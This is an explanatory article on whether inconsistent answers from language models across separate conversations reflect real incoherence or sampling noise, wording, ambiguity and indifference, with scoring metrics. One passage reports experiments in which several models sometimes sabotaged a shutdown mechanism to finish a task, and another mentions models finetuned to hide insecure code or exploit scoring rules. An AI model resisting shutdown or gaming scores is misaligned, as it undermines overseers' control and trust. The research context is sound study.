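# Telling real incoherence from sampling variation when a language model is questioned in separate conversations

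## What does it mean for a model's answers to cohere?

Researchers who want to know how far to trust a large language model often ask it related questions and check whether the answers fit together. Suppose a user asks a model for the probability that an event X will happen by the end of the year, and the model answers 0.62. In a second conversation, where the model can't see the first, the user asks for the probability that X will not happen by then, and the model answers 0.50. Exactly one of these outcomes will occur, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.12.

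The extra 0.12 may mean that the model's judgments about X contradict each other, but it could also come from chance in how the model generates text, differences in the wording of the two questions, an ambiguous phrase, the model's lack of a settled view, or its lack of access to each conversation during the other. Psychologists and economists faced the same difficulty with human subjects long before language models existed, and much of the method for handling it comes from them.

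### How a model arrives at 0.62

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. An answer such as "0.62" is therefore one draw from a probability distribution over possible answers, and the same prompt may yield "0.55" on the next try. This variation among answers to the same prompt is called sampling noise.

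A setting called temperature controls how much a model's answers vary from sample to sample. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the token's score and T is the temperature. To simplify, treat each whole answer as a single token, and suppose that at T = 1 the model gives 0.62 on 60 percent of tries, 0.55 on 30 percent and 0.50 on 10 percent. At T = 0.5 the shares become 78, 20 and 2 percent, and as T approaches zero the model gives 0.62 nearly every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the answers to one question agree with each other, but it doesn't make them agree with the answers to the opposite question, which have their own distribution and most likely value. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and since every token of that reasoning is sampled too, chance can affect the answer well before the model writes the final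 number.

A model's elicitation context is what it reads before it answers: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the wording of the question, the order of any options, and any earlier turns in the conversation. All of this has to fit in the context window, the text the model can take in at once. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". A developer who wants a model to take account of an earlier exchange has to supply it again or use one of OpenAI's tools for carrying it over. A model in a chat seems to remember earlier turns mostly because it reads the transcript again before each answer.

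Two separate conversations, meaning calls that each start from an empty history, therefore share only the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed). When the model gave 0.50, it had no access to the 0.62, whereas a person who had just answered the first question would remember their answer and could adjust the next one. Experimenters often want this isolation. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) put every question to seven models in a separate single-turn call so that no answer could influence another.

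### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherence is a relation among answers. A single answer, such as a probability of 0.62, can be coherent or incoherent only with the answer to a complementary question, meaning one whose answer is logically constrained by the first. The simplest case is a pair of questions about an event and its negation.

Accuracy is how well an answer matches the world, and a model can have coherence or accuracy without much of the other. For example, if a model gives a fair coin a 0.99 probability of heads and 0.01 of tails, its answers are perfectly coherent because they sum to 1, but they are badly wrong.

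Calibration is easy to confuse with coherence because both concern many answers at once. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies: of all the events to which it gives 0.6, about 60 percent happen. A calibrated model can still contradict itself about every event. Suppose 60 of 100 events happen. When asked whether each event will happen, the model always answers 0.6, which is perfectly calibrated. When asked whether each will fail to happen, it answers 0.2 for 50 events, of which 10 fail to happen, and 0.6 for the other 50, of which 30 fail to happen. These answers are also perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities for each event add up to 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1.

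Incoherence does set a minimum for the total error, though. The true probabilities of X and its negation add up to 1, so the errors in 0.62 and 0.50 must total at least 0.12, even if the pair doesn't show which number is wrong. Potash found a corresponding pattern using the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible hidden cause, weighted by how likely each cause is. All his questions had a known correct probability. Within each of the seven models, items with larger mismatches tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. He points out that part of this correlation is inevitable, because a larger mismatch raises the minimum total error.

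*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests whether logical consistency can be used to grade forecasts before the events resolve. The paper scores a range of models on ten logical rules and compares the results with the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. Forecasters with fewer violations were generally more accurate, so coherence can be a useful sign of accuracy, but the strength of the link depended heavily on the rule. The correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, while other checks were only weakly related to it. The team then built a forecaster that adjusted related forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. It did better on the checks the adjustment targeted, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

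### Two rules and the price of breaking them

The rule in the opening case is the complement rule:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

The residual, here 0.12, is the amount by which a set of answers misses the value a rule requires. The standard argument that a residual is a defect, and not just untidy, is based on betting, with a probability read as a price. An agent that gives X a probability of 0.62 should think $0.62 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if X happens. If it also gives the negation 0.50, it should think $0.50 is fair for a ticket that pays $1 if X doesn't happen. A bookmaker can then sell it both tickets for a total of $1.12, although exactly one of them will pay out $1.

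| | X happens | X fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on X, bought for $0.62 | +$0.38 | −$0.62 |
| Ticket against X, bought for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.12 | −$0.12 |

The agent loses 12 cents whatever happens. If its two numbers had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from it instead of selling them. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument with Frank Ramsey, introduced the word "incoherent" for degrees of belief that allow a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a theorem that any prices that break the laws of probability allow a Dutch book, and a converse theorem that, roughly, prices that obey those laws do not.

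Philosophers have raised several objections to this betting argument. The agent can decline to bet. A foolish bookmaker might take the wrong side and give the agent a sure gain. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse the pair, since losing both would leave no bus fare. For such reasons, many now treat the lost money as a dramatic illustration of a flaw in how the agent values things. Ramsey himself described a problem close to the worry about language models when he remarked that a person who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on the precise form in which the options were offered, which he thought absurd.

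Both bets must also be available at the same time. Talbott (2008), in a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through a version with two probabilities of 0.51 and notes that the agent could enter into both wagers at once. Answers from separate conversations aren't guaranteed to meet this condition. Somebody has to honor both prices at once, such as a company that posts the model's forecasts as standing offers. That company would lose 12 cents on every pair of tickets, even if the whole mismatch came from sampling noise. The loss therefore shows that the two prices are bad together, but not what produced them.

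The second rule is that preferences should be transitive: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The clearest way to break the rule is a cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses a job offer from 1955 to show how a cycle can lose an agent money. The candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more, so he gives the dean $20 to swap. He prefers B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, so he pays another $20. He prefers A to B for the same reason, so he pays a third $20 and ends up with his original contract and $60 less. This series of trades is called a money pump, and it can be repeated.

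A candidate who foresaw the whole scheme would stop after the first swap, because he prefers C to having A and less money. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. The dean now begins by offering to end the trading if the candidate pays a little to keep A. If he declines, the dean will offer him B, and if he declines that, C. The candidate reasons backwards. He would take C over A at the last step, so he would take B at the second, because he prefers B to C. His real choice at the start is therefore between B and A minus a small payment, and he prefers A even at that price. His foresight leads him to pay for something he could have kept for nothing.

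The classic money pump applies only to cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. An agent that is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, yet prefers A to C, also violates transitivity, but showing that such an agent can be exploited takes a more elaborate argument with lotteries. Gustafsson's version also assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last. An agent that changed its mind between offers might lose just as much money without ever having had cyclic preferences.

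### From clashing answers to clashing beliefs

Much research on language models infers from inconsistent answers that the model has inconsistent beliefs or preferences. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) lists papers that find models incoherent because they act differently when the same problem is framed differently, or because their stated probabilities violate the axioms of probability. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (Pal et al., 2025) includes a case in which a model keeps an answer it has low confidence in and abandons one it is more confident in.

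Inferring that a model is incoherent from two conflicting answers requires a further premise, that both answers report one state. If Ann puts the chance of X at 0.62 and Bob puts the chance of its negation at 0.50, they disagree, but neither has contradicted himself or herself. We can't tell from the numbers whether two conversations with a model are more like one person speaking twice or like Ann and Bob.

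Three imaginary models could each produce the opening case, giving 0.62 for X in one conversation and 0.50 for its negation in another. The first has a single estimate for X, 0.56, but by chance both of its reports come out 0.06 too high, so it gives 0.62 for X and 0.50 instead of 0.44 for the negation. The second forms a new estimate in every conversation, and happens to arrive at 0.62 for X in one and 0.50 in the other. If the user had also asked for the opposite probability in each conversation, it would have given 0.38 and 0.50, so its answers within each conversation would have been coherent. The third has fixed estimates of 0.62 for X and 0.50 for its negation, and gives the same two numbers however often anyone asks. Only the third has beliefs that clash, but one pair of answers can't distinguish it from the other two.

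Whether a model's answers cohere depends partly on what we count as the agent. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, meaning a particular set of weights, from the instance, meaning those weights together with a particular text in the context window. Two separate conversations involve one model and two instances, so a claim that the model contradicts itself is about whatever the two instances have in common. How much they have in common is an empirical question. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, a single number per case predicted the most capable models' answers to 16 different prompts rather well. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, similarly argue that attributing a goal or persona to a model presupposes that the model holds it stably. If each new sample may bring a persona that conflicts with the last, then saying that the model "has" a persona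 no longer refers to anything definite.

"Elicitation-context drift" is not an established term. It would fairly describe answers that shift because the elicitation context has changed, but it invites confusion because researchers already use "drift" for what happens within one conversation as it grows longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) studies "context drift", a model's divergence over successive turns, and finds that it levels off and that reminders of the goal reduce it. "Belief drift", in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), is a change in the stance of a model's responses as context accumulates, without adversarial prompting or changes to the weights. *ContextEcho* (2026) finds that "persona drift" in long coding sessions is already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and slightly weaker afterwards, so drift is not always gradual.

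The 0.62 and the 0.50 come from two conversations of one question each. Both conversations are too short for the model's behaviour to drift, and a model whose behaviour stayed constant over a thousand turns could still produce both numbers.

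## Why might a coherent agent answer differently in separate conversations?

A forecaster whose beliefs fit together perfectly could still tell one person that X has a 0.62 chance of happening and another that it has a 0.50 chance of not happening. She might round carelessly, or take the two questions to be about slightly different events. Language models can give mismatched answers for these reasons too, and for some that have no close human counterpart. A researcher can test for most of these causes by making a particular change to the experiment and seeing whether the mismatch goes away.

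### Chance, even at temperature zero

Sending the identical prompt many times controls for sampling noise. If the answers to one question range from 0.50 to 0.70, a residual of 0.12 from a single pair of answers is unremarkable, although working out how much of it is due to noise takes more care.

A developer can switch off the randomness by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. At best, this makes one answer repeatable. Even if one seed produces 0.62 every time, a different seed might have produced 0.55.

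In practice, a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

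Rounding can cause a language model to answer the same prompt differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. When two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, that difference can determine which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

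Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The rewritten calculations are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a test on a smaller model. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software has begun to adopt such calculations, but the type and number of processors and the numerical precision can also change a model's output at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats the batch effect as a problem for anyone who assumes that a prompt and a decoding rule determine the answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a seed doesn't control the provider's batches or hardware. Customers of a commercial service therefore usually can't do much about the batch effect, and repeats are still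 necessary at temperature zero.

The Feynman texts also show that answers can differ without contradicting each other. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of his birthplace are true.

### Questions with more than one reading

Suppose the question is whether a company will launch a new phone this year. "Launch" might mean announcing the phone or putting it on sale, and a model could coherently assign a probability of 0.62 to the first and 0.50 to the second. Asked in one conversation for the probability of a launch, it takes the word to mean the announcement and answers 0.62. Asked in another for the probability of no launch, it takes the word to mean the sale and answers 0.50. The answers add up to 1.12 rather than 1, even though the model's probabilities are consistent.

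Repeating the prompts may not help. If the negative wording tends to suggest sales and the positive wording an announcement, the average answers won't add up to 1 either. Defining "launch" and asking both questions again would control for this.

Ambiguous instructions can even make a model seem to have a hidden motive. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a simple task. The models had been told both to work through a series of problems and to allow a shutdown, and obeying the second instruction could mean failing at the first. This conflict could explain behavior that, as Graham and colleagues note, looks at face value like self-preservation.

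Graham's team cites a 2025 investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who tried a similar setup on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through some maths problems, the model was told that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted it as compliant only if it made that request straight away. When the instructions warned that a shutdown message might come and told the model to comply, it did so in 84 percent of 1,000 runs. That rose to all 1,000 runs when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should keep requesting problems.

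This doesn't quite prove that ambiguity was the only cause, because the new wording also made the order stronger. A model with a mild preference for continuing to run might obey a strong order but not a weak one. Better evidence comes from another test, which kept the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had finished the maths. The model complied every time. By then the task no longer competed with the shutdown, so a model unsure which to put first would have had no reason left to resist, while a model trying to preserve itself would have had as much reason as before. On that account, the 84 percent and the 16 percent reflect different runs settling a priority that the instructions left open, rather than two conflicting goals.

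Schlatter's team also found that resistance varied with how strong and clear the instruction was. To their surprise, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

### Details the question leaves out

A question can have a clear meaning and still omit something the answer depends on. For example, "Will the new bridge open?" has no deadline. A model might give the bridge a 30 percent chance of opening by the end of 2027 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. If it assumes the later date when asked whether the bridge will open, it answers 0.80. If it assumes the earlier date when asked whether the bridge will stay closed, it answers 0.70. The two answers sum to 1.50, which leaves a residual of 0.50 even though the model's beliefs are coherent.

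To rule this out, an experimenter can state the deadline, today's date and what counts as opening in the same words in both prompts. The experimenter can also ask the model to write down its assumptions along with its answer. This shows the difference directly, but the request changes the elicitation context and may change the answer.

Sometimes the application adds text to the prompt that the user doesn't see. Hydari and Iqbal describe systems that add retrieved documents, stored memories, lists of tools and policies to what the user typed. Two users can therefore type the same sentence while the model receives different prompts. To repeat a prompt exactly, a tester has to save the complete text that reached the model and send it again.

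A prompt may also leave out whose point of view to take. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had five models compare job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They told the models to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role changed the ratings significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions. The researchers chose these roles because they thought none of them should change the view of what makes a good letter, and they counted the shifts as instability. But probably not all of the shifts were instability, since an applicant might reasonably like a letter that a manager would reject. If so, a coherent judge would also answer differently in each role, and a prompt that names no role leaves the model to pick one.

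If so, a coherent judge would also answer differently in each role, and the model has to pick a role when the prompt doesn't specify one.

### Wording, order and labels

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change the answer. Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, collected 5,518 groups of equivalent factual questions and asked several models five versions from each group, at a temperature close to zero. Mixtral-8x7B, now an old model, got some versions right and others wrong in 868 groups, so it evidently had access to those facts but only under some wordings. When the prompt also contained five other phrasings of the question, the number of mixed groups fell to 263, even though the extra phrasings supplied no new facts.

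To detect variation caused by wording, an evaluator can write several versions of each question and send each version several times. If the answers differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version, the wording is affecting them.

In multiple-choice questions, the order of the options and their labels can also affect the answer. A model may favour whichever option comes first, or the option labelled A wherever it appears. *GYROval* (2026) reviews a dispute over which bias is stronger, and concludes that when a researcher can only see a model's text output, the only workable remedy is to permute the options. Telling the model that the order is random, or having it reason before answering, doesn't remove the bias.

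Khan's team measured how much such details affect answers to opinion surveys. They gave the five models 180 questions, reversed the order of the answer scale, and asked for either a number or the words of the chosen option. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Order effects look milder in newer results, at least on average. *PerSo* (2026) had 15 models choose between two persuaders presented in random order. Twelve picked the first between 45 and 58 percent of the time, and the other three leaned towards the second. But a balanced average can hide large changes on individual questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias, with "unknown" as one of three options,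 and rotated the options through all three positions. Any single rotation misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but the answers to 7.8 percent of the questions switched between "unknown" and a definite answer purely because of position.

Effects of an option's letter or position are harder to excuse than a misread question. Whether "yes" is option A or option B has no bearing on a phone launch, and an agent whose firm preferences changed with the letter would be open to Ramsey's complaint about choices that depend on the form of the offer. These effects are easiest to excuse when the agent is nearly indifferent between the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found position bias mainly where the two options had nearly the same utility (their value to the model, estimated from its other choices).

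### Choices between equals

An agent that is indifferent between two options but has to name one can pick by any rule. It can toss a coin or always say "A", and neither rule conflicts with its preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that a model can express indifference between two options by always choosing the one in the same position. When they asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. The model was therefore responding to the options, and $3,000 seems to lie in a range where it had no strong preference. The team routinely asked in both orders and averaged the answers, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. Across many models, this made the fitted utilities considerably better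 at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

However, averaging gives 50 percent both for a model that ignores the options and for one that weighs them and finds them equal. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare averaging to marking a student who always ticks the first box without reading the questions. If the examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student appears perfectly balanced between them.

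Researchers tested nine models on 18 dilemmas, with 20 answers in each order, and counted how often a model's most frequent letter stayed the same when the options swapped places, meaning that it now favored the other option. A model that picked letters at random with equal odds would do this on about 34 percent of dilemmas (the figure is below half because ties don't count). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did it on 11 of the 18, or 61 percent, when the researchers used it through a subscription client. The share was 39 percent through Anthropic's programming interface, and 22 percent with reasoning switched on.

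The team also scored how one-sided the model's choices were, from 0 for an even split on every dilemma to 1 for the same choice every time. Opus scored 0.34 in the client and 0.66 through the programming interface, where turning reasoning on barely changed the score. Its apparent neutrality therefore came largely from how the researchers accessed it. Won and colleagues claim only that the lower score can't be read as indifference, not that the higher one shows the model's true disposition.

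This weakens the general claim that always answering "A" shows indifference, but not the car example. A model that ignored the options would still have answered "A" at $10,000. Improving one option and asking again is therefore a better test of indifference than averaging over the two orders.

A simpler control is to let the model decline to choose. Mazeika's team had also used forced choices to compare human lives, and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions and three times, on two scales. The four-point scale made the model lean towards one country, while the five-point scale added "no preference" in the middle.

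On the four-point scale, a ranking of countries appeared, much as Mazeika's team had found. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Graham's team suggests that a model with no clear preference, when it has to name a country, may go by weak cues such as associations with the countries' names. Those cues would produce a ranking even if the model had no view about whose life is worth more.

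The result shows that the ranking depended on the format, but doesn't quite show that GPT-4o is indifferent. A model that leaned slightly towards one country could have learned in training that "no preference" is the proper answer to questions about human lives. The check from the previous example would help here too: an agent that is truly indifferent between saving ten people in one country and ten in another should prefer saving eleven in either country to saving ten in the other. If GPT-4o still answered "no preference", the answer would mean something other than equal value, perhaps a refusal to compare lives at all.

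### A test that leaves fewer excuses

Graham's team tried to control for ambiguity and indifference through the design of their questions. They wrote 175 short questions that a competent reader would understand in only one way, and that had either high stakes or a clear-cut answer. Examples include whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and whether someone who finds a wallet may keep the cash and mail the rest back. Others concern the model itself, such as what tools it has or whether it has goals its developers didn't intend. The model can reason first and answer in its own words. It can also say that a question is unclear, and saying so every time counts as a consistent position.

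The team sampled each model 20 times per question. Claude Opus 4.8 then acted as judge, reading all 20 answers side by side and sorting them into groups. Two answers belong in different groups if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both, so differences in phrasing or emphasis don't count. The score is the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and H is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If 19 answers say not to drive and one says it's fine, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05, and H = −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.20. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions.

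| Groups among 20 answers | Entropy in nats | Effective positions |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 agree | 0 | 1 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Five groups of 4 | 1.61 | 5 |

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06 nats. A model would get that score if one of its 20 answers differed from the others on three questions in ten, and all 20 agreed on the remaining questions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions.

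The team ran the same test on narrowly finetuned models, which researchers had trained further on a small, specialised set of examples, often to study bad behaviour. These models scored between 0.10 and 0.85 nats higher. The worst included a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Another version, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Hitler's biography, didn't seem to have a stable persona either, since it was as likely to bring up Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?"

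Some of the finetuned models' self-contradiction may come from lost ability. The insecure-code model fell from 94 to 78 percent on a standard set of school maths problems, and a model trained to exploit scoring rules fell to 74. Most of the other finetuned models lost nothing on the maths but still contradicted themselves more than the ordinary models did. The models trained on politically slanted economics answers returned to normal when the team mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, though it ran only a few such trials.

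A smaller experiment varied the prompt as well. The team asked each of 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat, and took 20 answers to each version. They split the entropy of all 60 answers to a question into the average spread within a version and the extra spread that appears when the versions are pooled. If a model always said "yes" to the neutral version and "no" to the threat, all of the spread between those two versions would be of the second kind. Where answers varied much, the spread within a version was several times larger than the extra spread from pooling, so most of the disagreement was present even when the prompt stayed the same.

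The method has high specificity, so it seldom labels a coherent model incoherent, but it is less sensitive, so it can miss a model that is incoherent. A model that contradicted itself in one conversation out of a hundred would have only an 18 percent chance of doing so in 20 samples. The questions also avoid the unclear and evenly balanced cases where models might have the most trouble, and Graham's team admits that its idea of a clear-cut answer overlaps with what companies train their models to say. For these reasons, the team doesn't claim that the ordinary models are coherent. It suggests that ambiguity and indifference may explain part of the incoherence that others have reported, and it disagrees with Hägele and colleagues on this point.

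The judge is another possible source of error. It is one of the models under test, and its instructions push it towards leniency by saying that a model is broadly consistent most of the time and warning against manufacturing contradictions. In the team's checks, it sorted all 87 artificial sets of answers correctly, and a smaller Anthropic model largely agreed with it. When the judge saw the same answers in a different order, it reached the same verdict on whether they held one position or several 92 percent of the time. The 8 percent disagreement matters little for the gap between ordinary and finetuned models, but it matters more for the ordinary models alone, because their answers split into several positions on only 6 to 29 percent of questions.

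The method's main limitation for the opening case is that it compares answers to one question only with each other, never with answers to its negation. The imaginary model with fixed estimates of 0.62 for X and 0.50 for its negation would give the same number all 20 times to either question, so it would get the best possible score, zero, on both.

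## How is a mismatch between a question and its negation scored?

Some answers are hard to grade because the outcome is years away, and others because the system is better at the task than anyone who could check it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes checking whether the answers are consistent with each other. In 2023, for example, nobody could know whether a forecaster was right to give Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. But a team has to get through the group stage to win the tournament, so if the same forecaster gave Argentina a 40 percent chance of getting through it, at least one of the two forecasts had to be wrong.

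The team first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. The engine rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. The engine ran in a deterministic mode, so these differences weren't due to chance.

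Language models are harder to judge because their answers vary by chance. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that a randomized model can break a rule by chance alone, and that averaging several outputs helps. They think this does little to excuse the model, since one that often contradicts itself at random is unsafe to rely on when the stakes are high. This is a fair point for a user who will see only one answer, but it doesn't settle whether the model's judgments are themselves incoherent.

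Their scores had another weakness, which Paleka and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Each rule had its own ad hoc score, and most of the scores were linear in the size of the mismatch. Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 to a question and its negation add up to 1.10, and answers of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, so a linear score rates the two pairs as equally bad. But the second pair is a much bigger disagreement for anyone insuring against the negation, because one answer implies that it has an 11 percent chance and the other gives it 1 percent.

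### A trader's guaranteed profit

Paleka's team replaced these scores with two metrics that apply to all ten of their rules. One of them, the arbitrage metric, builds on the Dutch book. A bookmaker who never changes prices can lose the same 12 cents again and again, so any residual, however small, leads to an unlimited loss. To get a finite score, the team lets the prices move as someone trades.

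The model's two answers become the opening prices in two markets, and a trader can move either price. Moving a price from p₀ to p₁ earns the trader ln(p₁/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) dollars if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

Let a be the model's answer for X and b its answer for the negation. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is then:

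- 2 ln p − ln a − ln(1 − b) if X happens
- 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln b if X doesn't happen

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where the two are equal. Solving for that point gives the score:

V(a, b) = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. The trader lowers the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns one cent whatever the outcome.

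The team counts a pair as a violation if V is at least 0.01. It chose this threshold to match the inconsistency of a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110 percent chance of winning a US presidential election.

### Counting outcomes in simulated worlds

The second metric, which the team calls frequentist, compares the model with an imaginary forecaster who has a perfect simulator of the world. To estimate the probability of X, this forecaster runs the simulator n times and reports the fraction of runs in which X happens. If the true probability is t, the reported fraction has mean t and variance t(1 − t)/n.

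When someone asks for the probability of the negation, the forecaster runs n new simulations and reports the fraction in which X doesn't happen. This answer has a mean of 1 − t and the same variance as the first. The two sets of runs are independent, so the variances of the answers add, and their sum has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2t(1 − t)/n). The two answers will therefore rarely add up to exactly 1, even though the forecaster's method is coherent.

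Paleka's team set n at 400. If t is 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum is then 0.035. A real pair counts as a violation if it misses 1 by more than 2.58 standard deviations, which would happen to the imaginary forecaster only about 1 percent of the time. Nobody knows the true probability, so the team substitutes the model's own answers in the formula for the variance:

v = |a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 )

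The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are 0 or 1. A violation is a v above 2.58/√400, or 0.129.

| Answers to X and its negation | Residual | Arbitrage score (limit 0.01) | Frequentist score (limit 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.59 | +0.09 | 0.008 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.62 and 0.50 | +0.12 | 0.015 | 0.172 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

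The opening case of 0.62 and 0.50 fails both tests. The pair with 0.89 and 0.01 scores far worse than the pair with 0.50 and 0.60, although their residuals are the same size.

### What a tolerance threshold cannot do

The team chose the number 400 so that the two metrics would agree on simple pairs, and didn't measure it from any model. They left estimating each forecaster's own noise to future work. The threshold therefore allows for the noise of the imaginary forecaster, which may be more or less than the noise of the model under test.

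Suppose a model's answers to a question and to its negation both have a mean of 0.5, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.05. The sum of the two answers then has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071, and will differ from 1 by 0.1 or more in about 16 percent of pairs. An evaluator would report that the model fails about one check in six, although its average answers are perfectly coherent. The imaginary forecaster's single answers have a standard deviation of only 0.025 at a mean of 0.5, so its failure rate would be about half a percent.

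The threshold can also miss real incoherence. A model that always answers 0.50 to a question and 0.54 to its negation passes every time, with an arbitrage score of 0.0016. Its answers don't vary, so the residual of 0.04 is persistent incoherence.

This makes failure rates hard to interpret. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the arbitrage limit on 58 percent of the negation pairs that Paleka's team built from forecasting websites and 52 percent of those built from news articles. If all its forecasts were near 0.5, each answer would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 for noise alone to produce the 58 percent. That would be a lot of variation for one question, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation, but checking this requires repeated answers to the same question.

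### Pairs that are not exact opposites

A residual can also come from the questions. For any two events A and B:

P(A) + P(B) = 1 + P(both happen) − P(neither happens)

The two probabilities must sum to 1 only if exactly one of the events must happen. In forecasting, whether an event counts as having happened depends on the resolution criteria, the detailed rules for settling a question as Yes or No, and these rules may not cover every case.

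Paleka's team illustrates its data format with the question "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" It resolves as Yes only if at least one person arrives alive and goes outside. Suppose someone writes the opposite question as "Will SpaceX fail to land anyone on Mars before 2030?" If a crew lands but never leaves the ship, both questions resolve as No. A coherent forecaster who gives that outcome a 3 percent chance should give the two questions probabilities that add up to 0.97.

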